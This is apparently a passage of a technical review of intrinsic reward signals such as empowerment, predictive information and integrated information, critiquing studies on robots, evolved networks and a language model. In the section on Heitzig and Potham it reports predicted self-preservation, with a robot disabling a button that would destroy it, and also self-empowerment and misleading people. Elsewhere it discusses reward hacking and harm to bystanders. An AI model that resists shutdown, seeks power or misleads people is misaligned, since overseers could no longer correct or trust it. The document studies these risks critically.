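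This is good evidence for the assistant, but weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per user, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. Ellis and colleagues also use the unpredictability of the programmer's next words as a rough upper bound on the mutual information, which they never compute. If a programmer chooses among 16 equally good names for a variable, the choice counts as 4 bits, like the choice of a colour on the panel. This mistake does little harm in a code editor, because the programmer only has to type the name. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create "a general power-seeking agent", a risk they say their own method doesn't pose.

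A problem with ordinary training gives some reason to want an empowerment signal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how language models can disempower their users, tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's replies by how likely people are to prefer them. It reports that the model sometimes scored replies with the potential to disempower the user higher than available alternatives without that potential. The 360 prompts were artificial and designed to elicit such replies, so they can't show how common the problem is in practice. The paper calls for preference models that explicitly account for empowerment, but that doesn't mean channel capacity is the right measure.

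### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers its user may do so at the expense of someone else. Yang and colleagues tested this on 5 × 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way or into it. The user and the bystander each walked toward goals that kept reappearing in new places. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often it was lower, in 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

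| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the empowering assistant pushed boxes toward a bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

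The comparison is less damaging to empowerment than it looks from the headline figures. Yang and colleagues count any decrease, however small, so a rate near 50% doesn't show that bystanders lose control on average. The empowering assistant also did much less harm than the goal-inferring one when both had the most abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the empowerment estimate assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for that movement and gave the assistant little reason to stop it. That protection comes from how they computed the estimate, and an assistant that accounted for how freezing the bystander makes the user's future more predictable might well freeze them.

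Rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment helped some bystanders. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the retrained assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward as a result. The designer also has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and the assistant needs to know what actions each bystander can take.

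### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that channel capacity is the wrong measure of human power, because it ignores people's goals and the mistakes they make. A robot that maximised it would offer a person as many options as possible, even if the person couldn't cope with them. Their alternative starts with a set of possible goals. For each goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would reach it, discounted for delay, and define the person's power as

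power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Four goals that the person can reach with certainty give 2 bits. Four goals with a probability of one half each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so reliable options count for much more than doubtful ones. The measure also limits how many options are worth offering. For a person whose choices are somewhat random, Heitzig and Potham derive a best menu size of about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With β = 3, this is about 19 options.

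They combine several people's power with a formula that gives most weight to those with the least. At one setting, if four people each start with 1 bit of power, no gain to three of them can make up for the fourth dropping to none. This would discourage a robot assistant from sacrificing a bystander for its user, provided that the robot's model includes the bystander.

Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the proposal in experiments, and their analysis predicts some troubling behaviour. The robot would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because people would have less power if they lost it permanently. It might acquire more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour where false beliefs would help those people reach their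 goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

The measure doesn't remove the problem of useless control either. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one of the goals. If each colour on the panel is a separate goal, giving someone the panel adds 16 attainable goals, and a person with no other options would gain 4 bits of power. Treating all the colours as one goal would prevent this, but then the designer has to decide which differences could matter to people.

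## Rewards for how strongly a system's parts are connected

An agent can have high empowerment while standing still, because empowerment depends on what it could do. Predictive information depends on what the agent actually experiences. It is the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of observations. A whole past and a whole future are usually too much to compute with. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, therefore compare each sensor reading S only with the next one, S′:

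I(S; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

The first term is high when the readings vary a lot, and the second is low when each reading predicts the next. The reward is therefore high only when the readings are both varied and predictable.

Suppose a robot senses only which of eight compass directions it is facing:

| Behaviour | Variety of readings | Uncertainty about the next reading | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
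| Standing still | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Facing a random direction at each step | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Turning one place left or right at random | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Spinning through all eight in order | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

No behaviour can earn more than 3 bits, the entropy of eight equally likely readings. The best policy for this robot is to spin on the spot forever. The robot earns nothing extra for going anywhere, and the reward does not fade once the robot can predict the whole cycle, as a reward for learning would.

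Noise can also earn this reward if it changes slowly. A television that shows a new random picture at every step gives a reward of 0 bits. If it instead has 1,024 pictures and switches to a random one only once in a hundred steps on average, each picture predicts the next almost perfectly, and an agent that just watches earns about 9.8 bits per step. The one-step formula also does not capture longer patterns. If a lamp is on for two steps and off for two, its current state gives no information about the next one, so the reward is zero. Yet the last two states together predict the next one perfectly.

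A real robot's body rules out most of the simple tricks. In 2006 Prokopenko and others evolved a snake-like robot, which moved more robustly when its fitness included predictive information than when only distance counted. Zahedi and colleagues recount experiments from 2008 and 2010 in which maximising one-step predictive information produced coordinated movement among robots that were physically joined but separately controlled. In 2013 Martius and others trained a robot's controller with a version of this measure computed over short stretches of time. Walking and crawling gaits are repeated cycles, so the behaviour that earns these robots the reward is close to what the designer wants.

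### Adding predictive information to a task reward

Zahedi and colleagues then added predictive information to a task reward with a fixed weight, and compared the results on three tasks:

- Swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it. The task reward was zero unless the pole was within 5° of upright. Balancing keeps the readings constant, so it conflicts with the intrinsic reward. Small weights sped up early learning, but the benefit wasn't significant, and the largest weight led to a worse final result.
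- Walking on flat ground with six legs. The controller suited the task and learned it quickly anyway, so the intrinsic reward had no noticeable effect.
- Escaping from a walled arena with six legs. The robot received no task reward until it was outside.

The intrinsic reward made a large difference only in the arena. The table shows roughly how many updates the robot needed, averaged over 30 runs, before it could get 5 metres beyond the walls:

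| Height of the walls | Task reward only | With a 1% intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The robots with an intrinsic reward learned faster, but by the end of training they did no better than the others, and some did worse. A reward for entropy alone worked just as well in the arena and better on the cart. Zahedi and colleagues explain that a robot that has not yet found a task reward needs something to keep it trying new movements, and entropy is enough for that. They generally advise against adding the two rewards with a fixed weight, and suggest lowering the weight over time or combining the rewards another way.

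Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, multiplied the rewards instead and reported clear gains. Their simulated robot had six legs, with 24 joint movements to control, and its task was to walk forward. Leaving out some scaling, its reward was

r = r_task^ξ · r_MI^(1−ξ)

where r_MI is the predictive information of each joint sensor, averaged over the sensors, and ξ is the weight on the task. They ran 30 robots at each of five values of ξ. With the task reward alone (ξ = 1), some robots learned to walk fast, but more than half made no significant progress. The robots with ξ = 0.75 were the fastest, whether judged by the best run, the average or the median. Those with ξ = 0.25 or 0 never walked fast.

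Multiplying the task and intrinsic rewards gives some protection against spinning on the spot. A robot that goes nowhere has a task reward of zero, so the product is zero however high its predictive information is. With a sum, it would still receive the intrinsic reward. But a product can favour a slower gait. Suppose one gait scores 1 for speed and 0.5 for predictive information, while another scores 0.9 for both. With ξ = 0.75, the faster gait gets a reward of 0.84 and the slower one gets 0.9.

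Montúfar and colleagues think the intrinsic reward smooths out the poor solutions in which robots get stuck, while preserving the best ones. That is true only if the fastest gaits also have high predictive information. The correlation of 0.79 between speed and predictive information in their data makes the idea plausible, but a correlation across all runs doesn't show that the very best gaits were preserved.

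The choice between a product and a sum can't fully explain why the two groups reached different conclusions, because Montúfar and colleagues got similar results with a weighted sum in a supplementary experiment. The difficulty of the task probably matters more. Their robot usually got stuck without help, and Zahedi and colleagues also found their largest gains where the task reward gave little guidance. The length of training could matter too. Montúfar and colleagues stopped every run after about 30,000 updates, when the robots with ξ = 0.5 were still improving, so any long-term harm may not have had time to appear. The learning methods also differed, as Montúfar and colleagues used a controller with built-in randomness and estimated from the robot's experience how to improve it, while Zahedi and colleagues tried random changes to deterministic controllers and compared whole episodes. Neither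 paper separates these possible causes, but the results of both are consistent with predictive information helping a robot get started on a hard movement task.

Rewarding predictive information can also do harm. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) evolved small networks either to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, or to produce an unpredictable string of zeros and ones. When they multiplied each network's fitness by a term for predictive information, fewer runs produced a perfect performer in either task. They suggest that predictive information favours networks that only react to their current input, whereas both tasks need memory.

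### Integrated information

Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much the parts of a system depend on one another, whereas predictive information treats the stream of observations as a whole. Φ comes from integrated information theory, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, which holds that a system's level of consciousness corresponds to its Φ. A designer could use Φ as a reward without accepting the theory.

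The calculation compares an intact system with the same system after a cut. For example, two units can each be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. In one network, each unit copies the other's last state, while in another, each unit copies its own. In both networks, the pair's current state fully determines its next state, so the pair as a whole carries 2 bits from one step to the next.

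We can cut the pair in two and predict each unit from its own past alone. If each unit copies itself, its past still predicts it perfectly, at 1 bit per unit, so the cut loses no information and Φ is 0. If the units copy each other, a unit's own past gives no information about its next state, so the cut loses all 2 bits and Φ is 2.

This is a simplified version of Φ, which Schossau and colleagues write as

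Φ = Σ H(Xᵢ | Xᵢ′) − H(X | X′)

Here X is the current state of the whole system, Xᵢ is the state of one unit, and the prime marks the next step. The formula always separates every unit from every other. The full theory instead uses whichever cut makes the least difference, and that cut can remove connections in only one direction.

The simplified formula and the full theory can give different answers. Suppose an outside source sets the first unit at random and the second unit copies the first. The simplified formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Under the full theory Φ is 0, because the second unit has no effect on the first, so cutting that direction changes nothing. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) explains that any feedforward network, in which signals never return to where they started, has a Φ of 0 for the same reason. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer,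 van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) compares four measures from different versions of the theory and notes that they share a core idea but are calculated in significantly different ways. A designer would have to choose one, and that choice could decide whether a feedforward network earns any reward.

The computation required is a more immediate obstacle, because the number of possible cuts grows faster than exponentially with the number of units. Schossau and colleagues describe exact calculation as cumbersome for 16 units if it has to cover every network in an evolving population, and essentially infeasible above 24. The 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* can be divided in about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷ ways.

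### Integration in evolved networks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, studied whether networks become more integrated when they evolve to do something difficult. Their "animats" were simulated creatures with two sensors, two motors and up to four units in between. Blocks fell diagonally, and each animat had to move sideways to catch some sizes and avoid others. The researchers selected animats only for how many blocks they handled correctly, and measured Φ separately. They ran 50 populations on each of four tasks for 60,000 generations:

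| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

The last column shows how closely the two rose together within each line of descent, where 1 is perfect agreement. The link was strongest in Task 4, which needs the most memory. An animat in Task 1 can tell a large block from a small one from one reading, because only a large block covers both sensors. In Task 4, it has to combine at least three successive readings. The animats had so few units that they had to reuse them through feedback loops to store that much, and feedback raises Φ. All eight lines that scored above 90% in Task 4 had evolved integrated networks.

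Easier tasks didn't require integration. In Task 1, 13 of the 50 lines reached a perfect score, and seven of those had a Φ of 0. In one of the seven, the network became integrated, then lost its integration in a mutation that also sharply raised its score. In Task 2, six of the 22 perfect lines had a Φ of 0. Albantakis later described the integrated and non-integrated perfect networks from Task 1 as equally fit. She adds that a feedforward network could in principle solve any task, given enough units and time.

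Φ can even fall as behaviour improves. In *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*, Pae and Krichmar (2025) evolved simulated robots to steer toward or away from a light. Over 1,000 generations the robots steered more accurately, but their Φ decreased in all four versions of the task. The ideal robot for these tasks is just two light sensors wired directly to two motors, so feedback among the four middle units was unnecessary. This fits the animat studies, in which Φ rose mainly when a small network needed memory.

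Langer and colleagues studied learning instead of evolution, using simulated robots that learned to avoid walls. Robots that predicted their observations better tended to have higher integrated information (Φ). The correlation was weak in some cases but grew with the size of the robot's internal model. When the robots learned every part of that model at once, most ended up repeating a single turn, left or right. They were not rewarded for Φ or for predictive information, and the circling looks like a failure of the learning process, so circling is not in itself evidence of a bad reward.

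### Φ as a reward

All these researchers measured Φ in networks trained or selected for something other than Φ. A demanding task can force a small network to become integrated, but a network can also become integrated without such a task. The two units that copy each other have a high Φ for their size even if they aren't connected to any sensor or motor. A ring of ten units, each copying its neighbour, would score 10 bits on the simplified formula if all its states were equally likely.

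How easily a network could exploit this reward depends on how the designer measures Φ. If the designer estimates it from the states the network actually passes through, the ring needs some random input to keep its states varied. The full theory is based on every state the network could be in, so the ring's wiring would be enough even if the ring stayed idle. No one has reported a network that learned to do this.

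A reward for Φ would also count against good solutions. The seven feedforward lines that performed perfectly in Task 1 would have received no reward for Φ, and the mutation that improved one of them by removing its feedback would have lowered its reward.

Schossau and colleagues came closest to testing Φ as a reward. They repeated their two evolution experiments with the simplified Φ in place of predictive information:

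fitness = 1.1^performance × (1 + Φ/Φ_max)

In both tasks, over 128 runs per condition, the networks improved faster and reached a higher average score than networks selected for performance alone. The researchers think the extra term preserves mutations that make a network more capable but don't yet affect its behaviour. Without the term, such mutations would often disappear by chance before a later mutation made them useful.

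The formula is hard to exploit because the Φ term can at most double a network's fitness, while handling eight more of the 80 blocks correctly more than doubles it. A highly integrated but useless network would soon die out. In the block task, a bonus for a longer genome, which leaves room for more connections, helped more than Φ did, so the benefit wasn't specific to Φ.

When the researchers selected for Φ without rewarding the task, Φ rose as expected, but performance on the random-number task barely changed. Φ therefore seems useful as a minor addition to a task reward, at least in small evolving networks, but there is no sign that it could replace one.

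### A language model rewarded for intrinsic information

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to language models, which are far too large for an exact calculation of Φ. They computed a reward from the text a model writes:

1. The model answers a question. Each token has an internal representation, a long list of numbers, which the method adjusts to take account of the question.
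2. A standard statistical technique compresses each list to between three and six numbers.
3. Each number becomes 1 if it is above the average and 0 if it is below. These are the "units". With four units, every token is in one of 16 states.
4. The method counts how often each state follows each other state from one token to the next, and turns the counts into a table of probabilities.
5. It computes a score for each token from the table and adds up the scores.
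6. The model trains by reinforcement learning on this score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

The researchers first tried Φ as the score, but their computing resources limited them to three units. Accuracy hardly changed. Most versions they tried made answers shorter during training, but training on accuracy alone shortened them more. They also argue, citing two papers from 2019, that Φ does not always have a well-defined value.

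They therefore switched to "intrinsic information", which is an early step in the calculation of Φ. For a token in state s, the forward-looking part is the largest value, over all possible next states s′, of

p(s′ | s) · log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p_avg(s′)]

where p_avg(s′) is the average probability of s′ over all possible starting states. A similar term looks back at the preceding state, and the score is the sum of the two. It is high when each state strongly determines its neighbours.

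Intrinsic information is much closer to predictive information than to Φ. A text whose tokens ran through all 16 states in a fixed order would earn log₂ 16 = 4 bits per token from the forward part alone, for the same reason that the spinning robot earns 3 bits. The formula also doesn't divide the system into parts. It gives the two-unit networks described above the same score whether the units copy each other or themselves, so it can't detect the integration that Φ was designed to measure.

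The score measures a statistical property of text as the model represents it, not how the network itself works. Its units are features of successive tokens rather than parts of the network that act on one another, and the table records which features tended to follow which. The same calculation would work on an answer that a person had written, provided the model supplied the representations. A high score would therefore not show that the model had more causal structure inside. Akbari and colleagues say plainly that the features they reward do not imply that a model is conscious, but they also describe the score as a measure of "token-level consciousness", which goes well beyond what the calculation supports.

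In preliminary runs, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on school-level arithmetic problems. The results depended heavily on how much text went into each table of probabilities:

| Text used for each table | Length of answers compared with accuracy-only training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | About 60% shorter | 71%, a drop of 9% |
| Several answers to the same question | Over 30% shorter | About 80%, no loss |
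| All the answers in a batch | 5% longer | About 80%, no loss |

Akbari and colleagues suggest that a model with stronger links between tokens writes more compactly. Another possible reason for the shorter answers is that short texts give unreliable counts. If a state appears only once in an answer, the table gives its one observed successor a probability of 1, even if that token came next by chance. A model could then raise its score by writing so little that chance sequences look predictable. This would explain why the effect was strongest when each table came from a single answer and disappeared when the researchers pooled a whole batch. It is only a guess, though, and the incentive to write less would have to outweigh the effect of adding up the scores of all the tokens, which should by itself favour longer answers.

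For the main experiment, the researchers pooled several answers to each question and trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. They tested it on similar problems (MATH-500), on an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown) and on difficult science questions (GPQA). The table gives the average number of tokens per answer, with accuracy in brackets:

| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown | GPQA |
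|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 2,831 (89%) | 1,189 (30%) | 5,753 (17%) |
| Accuracy only | 2,930 (90%) | 2,283 (37%) | 5,172 (40%) |
| Accuracy and intrinsic information, four units | 2,248 (89%) | 1,078 (35%) | 3,988 (23%) |
| Accuracy and intrinsic information, five units | 2,059 (89%) | 1,068 (30%) | 4,846 (23%) |

Both trained versions also received a reward for correct answers, so accuracy-only training is a better comparison than the base model for judging what intrinsic information added. On GPQA, the four-unit model's answers were 23% shorter than those of the model trained only for accuracy, but its accuracy was 17 percentage points lower. On MATH-500 and Countdown, its answers were also considerably shorter, with accuracy only one or two points lower. Akbari and colleagues emphasise the GPQA comparison with the base model, where the four-unit model's answers were 31%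 shorter and no less accurate.

GPQA normally offers four possible answers to each question, so random guessing should get about 25% right. The base model and both models trained on intrinsic information scored below that, which suggests that some of their answers were unfinished or in a form the scoring didn't recognise. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how the models presented their answers.

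Another drawback appeared when the researchers had each model answer every question five times and took the most common answer. On Countdown, this raised the base model's accuracy from 30% to 58%, but the two models trained on intrinsic information reached only 39% and 33%. Training had made their text more predictable, so their five attempts may have been too similar for a vote to correct many mistakes.

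Akbari and colleagues write that "over-optimization" of intrinsic information lowered accuracy in some runs, but they don't describe any of this as reward hacking. The single-answer runs would count as reward hacking if the model gained more reward from intrinsic information than it lost by giving wrong answers. The fall in accuracy isn't enough to show this, because unstable training could also have caused it. Akbari and colleagues attribute one especially large drop to a table with too many states for the number of tokens, which could have made the reward misleading, the training unstable, or both.

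The case is weaker for GPQA. The four-unit model did slightly better on it than the base model, but lacked most of the improvement that accuracy-only training achieved. Hard science questions may need longer reasoning than a reward for tightly linked tokens encourages.

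## What the rewards select for when compared side by side

Viteri and colleagues work out the best policies mathematically, so a learner's failures don't affect their comparison of what different rewards favour. They judge each policy by the evidence it collects.

### When one policy explores better than another

Their criterion is based on what an agent's history reveals about experiences it didn't have. The real world is one of a set of possible worlds. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone who has A's history, but doesn't know which world is real, could turn it into a history drawn with the same probabilities as B's in every possible world. This person can toss coins and wait for A to collect more data.

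Suppose one agent opens a box and reads the number inside, while a second agent rolls a fair die next to it. Anyone with the first agent's history can simulate the second's by rolling a die, but can't work out the number in the box from a list of die rolls. The first agent therefore explores strictly better, even if the die rolls are more varied.

An imitation can also be partly right. Its error is the largest gap, across all events and worlds, between the probability it gives an event and the true probability. A perfect imitation has an error of 0, and one that replaces a hidden yes-or-no answer with a coin toss has an error of 1/2.

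### The alarm

In the main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action is permanent. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on but the agent doesn't find this out.

After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. On an alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing, whichever mode it chose. On a display step in play mode, the agent sets a digit by picking one of two buttons, and a fair coin sets the digit's colour. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display.

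An inspector's history can stand in for a player's. The colours need only coin tosses, the digits follow from the buttons the player would have pressed, and the alarm observations are the same. A player's history can't stand in for an inspector's, because an alarm that has stayed silent so far might still ring later. If the agent inspects with probability s, it has the answer with that probability and otherwise has to guess, so

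error = (1 − s)/2

Always inspecting is therefore the best way to explore, but three familiar kinds of reward favour playing.

The count reward is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that has appeared N times before. After an inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, so the reward soon shrinks. By direct calculation, an inspector can earn at most about 20 in 100 steps, while a player earns about 30 even if it always presses the same button. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policies never inspect in any run of 64 steps or more. Over an endless run, every policy's total is infinite and its average is zero, so the reward favours neither choice.

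The prediction-error reward favours playing if the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm step, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The coloured digits give a player 1 bit of surprise at every display step, while the dark display gives an inspector none. The player is also more surprised on average at the alarm steps, because it doesn't know whether the alarm will ring. At the first alarm step, its average surprise is 0.81 bits. An inspector's is 0.5 bits, the average of 1 bit if it knows the alarm will ring and 0 if it knows it won't. The best policies play at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient doesn't make it inspect.

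Empowerment is 1 bit whenever a player can set the digit. It is zero at alarm steps, and always zero after an inspection. Its long-run average is therefore

average empowerment = (1 − s)/2 bits per step

This is also the formula for the error. The match is partly a coincidence, since one ½ comes from the display being active every other step and the other from half of all guesses being wrong. Still, an agent that maximises empowerment here also maximises its error.

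The error stays at 1/2 only because the criterion measures accuracy in the worst possible world, and there is always a world in which the alarm rings later still. After ten silent alarm steps, a player would put the chance of a later ring at about one in a thousand, so its guess would nearly always be right. A designer who cares about average accuracy might not mind the error. But playing would be rewarded more even without this worst-case criterion. If the hidden fact were a yes or no that only inspection revealed, the display would still score higher under all three rewards, and the player would never learn the answer.

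### Entropy, occupancy and skills

Viteri and colleagues tested three more rewards in separate environments with only a few states. In each environment, one opening action reveals a hidden bit, and the agent then stays in the state it reaches.

In the state entropy example, one action is informative because it leads to the state that matches the hidden bit, and the other leads to either state at random. For a given value of the hidden bit, the informative action always leads to the same state, so it adds no entropy, while the random action adds 1 bit. The policies that maximize state entropy therefore never take the informative action, which leaves an error of 1/2.

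The maximum occupancy principle rewards both random actions and random results. With equal weights on the two, the best policy reads the hidden bit one time in three, leaving an error of 1/3. Reading has one outcome and the noisy action has two, and this policy makes all three equally likely, for a total reward of 1.58 bits. Dropping the reward for random results would raise the chance of reading to only one half.

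The last of the three rewards comes from Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), a 2019 method by Eysenbach and colleagues for learning a set of distinct behaviours without a task. The agent draws a skill label Z at random at the start of each run, and its policy depends on the label as well as the state. Training maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

The mutual information is high when the states S that the agent visits reveal which skill it is using. The entropy term keeps its actions A varied within each skill. In practice, a second network, the discriminator, predicts the skill from the state, much as the decoder for empowerment predicts actions. The agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the correct skill.

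DIAYN resembles empowerment, but with whole behaviours in place of single actions, and it seems to share the same weakness. An agent with 16 skills could earn the full 4 bits from the 16-colour panel by having each skill choose a different colour.

In the DIAYN example, the agent has two skills and three opening actions. One action reads the hidden bit, and each of the others leads to its own labelled state. If both skills read the bit, they would end in the same state and the discriminator couldn't tell them apart. So at most one skill can read it, and the agent reads it in at most half its runs. The agent may never read it at all, since the two labelled states distinguish the skills just as well. The remaining error is between 1/4 and 1/2.

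### Evidence in stages

A reward for changing beliefs can also favour the wrong evidence. In another example, the hidden fact consists of four random bits, which makes 16 equally likely worlds. The agent can see all four bits at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table shows the total reward without discounting:

| Reward for each change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
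|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared change in their square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

For absolute change, the simplest case, seeing everything at once raises one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 15/8. Seeing one bit doubles the probability of eight worlds and rules out the other eight, a total change of 1. Each later bit adds another 1, so three one-bit observations earn 3, more than a single observation that reveals all four bits. The Hellinger and absolute rewards also prefer the staged observations at any discount factor of 0.9 or above. Both rewards choose inspection in the alarm environment, so passing that test does not guarantee that a reward will favor the more informative option.

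### When information gain works

Expected information gain avoids this problem because its total depends only on how much uncertainty remains at the end, not on the steps taken to get there. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total rises with every strict improvement in exploration if:

- the set of possible worlds is finite, as are the sets of actions and observations;
- the agent starts with a positive probability for every world;
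- the agent updates its beliefs exactly.

The same holds for the Brier reward. No policy has to be able to identify the real world for the theorem to apply.

A finite set matters because information gain is an average over worlds, while the criterion depends on the worst one. If the least likely world has a starting probability of 0.01, an average error of 0.0001 means that no world has an error above 0.01. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, with no smallest probability. Every policy in that example collects 2 bits in the long run, so the undiscounted total is the same for inspecting and playing. The guarantee also holds for some infinite sets that meet stricter mathematical conditions.

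The guarantee can fail under discounting, even with finitely many worlds. Suppose one door reveals one hidden bit immediately, while another reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the quick door is worth 1 bit and the slow one about 0.73, so the agent picks the door that reveals less. Most practical agents discount future rewards, and their beliefs are at best approximate.

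Compression progress, a version of learning progress that rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its records, doesn't have this guarantee. In a two-button example, one button shows a hidden bit and the other shows a coin toss, and the result then repeats forever. The two buttons' records look alike. If the designer fixes the compressor before deciding which button does what, then for at least one arrangement, at least one optimal policy presses the useless button. The proof doesn't cover a compressor designed with knowledge of the arrangement.

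Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the errors in imitating an infinite list of alternative experiments. No algorithm can compute it accurately for every policy. In a test of finite versions on 22 small sets of worlds, policies chosen to minimise average imitation error had a lower worst-case error than Brier policies in 18 cases, the same error in two and a higher error in two. In an earlier benchmark, which used a different version of the score and a different measure of success, the score never beat Brier, tying five times and losing five times. The practical case for the new score is therefore weak.

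All the proofs concern ideal maximisers, not trained agents, which may collect useful evidence during training by trying actions that their final policies avoid. The environments are also tiny and were designed to show differences between the rewards. The proofs establish that a reward can favour poor exploration even with perfect optimisation, but not how often this happens in large environments.

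### Comparing measures with human play

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, took nearly the opposite approach, recording 2.1 billion steps of behaviour from existing agents and calculating the intrinsic measures afterwards. The agents played *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and a wood-chopping task in *Minecraft*. Some had trained on the task reward, on curiosity or on both. One acted at random and another did nothing.

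To make the calculations manageable, the researchers shrank each screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They measured similarity to human play by dividing the number of distinct screens that both the agent and human players saw by the number that either saw. The correlations cover 26 pairs of agent and game:

| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with similarity to human play |
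|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Input entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with human similarity than task reward did. Empowerment, calculated from the actions the agents actually took, correlated about as strongly as task reward. With a different measure of similarity, all three intrinsic measures had higher correlations (0.66 to 0.77) than task reward (0.26).

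"Human-like" here means little more than seeing some of the same screens as human players. The highest overlap was only 1.2% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 3.5% in *Breakout*. An agent that sees few screens can't overlap much with anyone, so the similarity score partly measures variety, as input entropy does. The agent that did nothing scored lowest on every measure, which probably strengthens all the correlations.

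These results can help a designer choose measures to investigate, or judge agents that were not trained on those measures, but they can't show what would happen if an agent maximised one. Among ordinary agents, playing well tends to bring up new screens, so variety and human-like play rise together. An agent trained for variety could find another way to get it, and variety would then no longer indicate human-like play.

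In *Minecraft*, the agent that acted at random had the highest input entropy and information gain. Matusch and colleagues suspect that its random camera movements produced many images that looked different. An agent trained on either measure would be rewarded for swinging the camera around.

The results also depend on how a designer calculates the measure. The version of information gain in the table counts each distinct transition once. A version that counts every repetition had a correlation of −0.36 with human similarity, so this seemingly technical choice reversed the result.

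### Comparing trained agents with fruit flies

Training agents on each reward gives more direct evidence of what optimising it produces. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 intrinsic rewards, using a simulated fruit-fly body. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning or grooming. The movements drew on recordings of real flies, but the intrinsic reward was the only training signal.

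After 50 million decisions, the researchers placed each agent on a virtual ball without sight or smell. They compared nine half-hour runs with recordings of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. In those flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicts whether the next turn will be left or right, 8 to 15 seconds ahead. The table shows how accurately a simple classifier could make the same prediction for the flies and for the two closest agents, where guessing would score 50%:

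| Prediction based on | Flies | DIAYN | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 66.5% | 82.1% | 65.4% |
| Movement alone | 60.5% | 74.7% | 66.3% |

Never Give Up, which rewards novelty both within an episode and over the agent's lifetime, came closer to the flies' accuracy, but Kutscher and colleagues favour DIAYN because its internal activity was about 1.1 times as informative as its movement, the same ratio as in the flies. DIAYN also reproduced more of the variation between individual flies. Its skills covered much of the range between one fly that turned right 543 times and left 27 times and another that turned right twice and left 140 times.

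Part of that match may come from the design of the test. Each DIAYN run kept one skill for the full half hour, so the test compared nine deliberately different behaviours. An untrained DIAYN network on the same schedule varied much less, which suggests the training mattered too. Small differences in how the flies were mounted may have caused some of their turning bias. The classifier might also do well on DIAYN just by recognising a skill that usually turns left.

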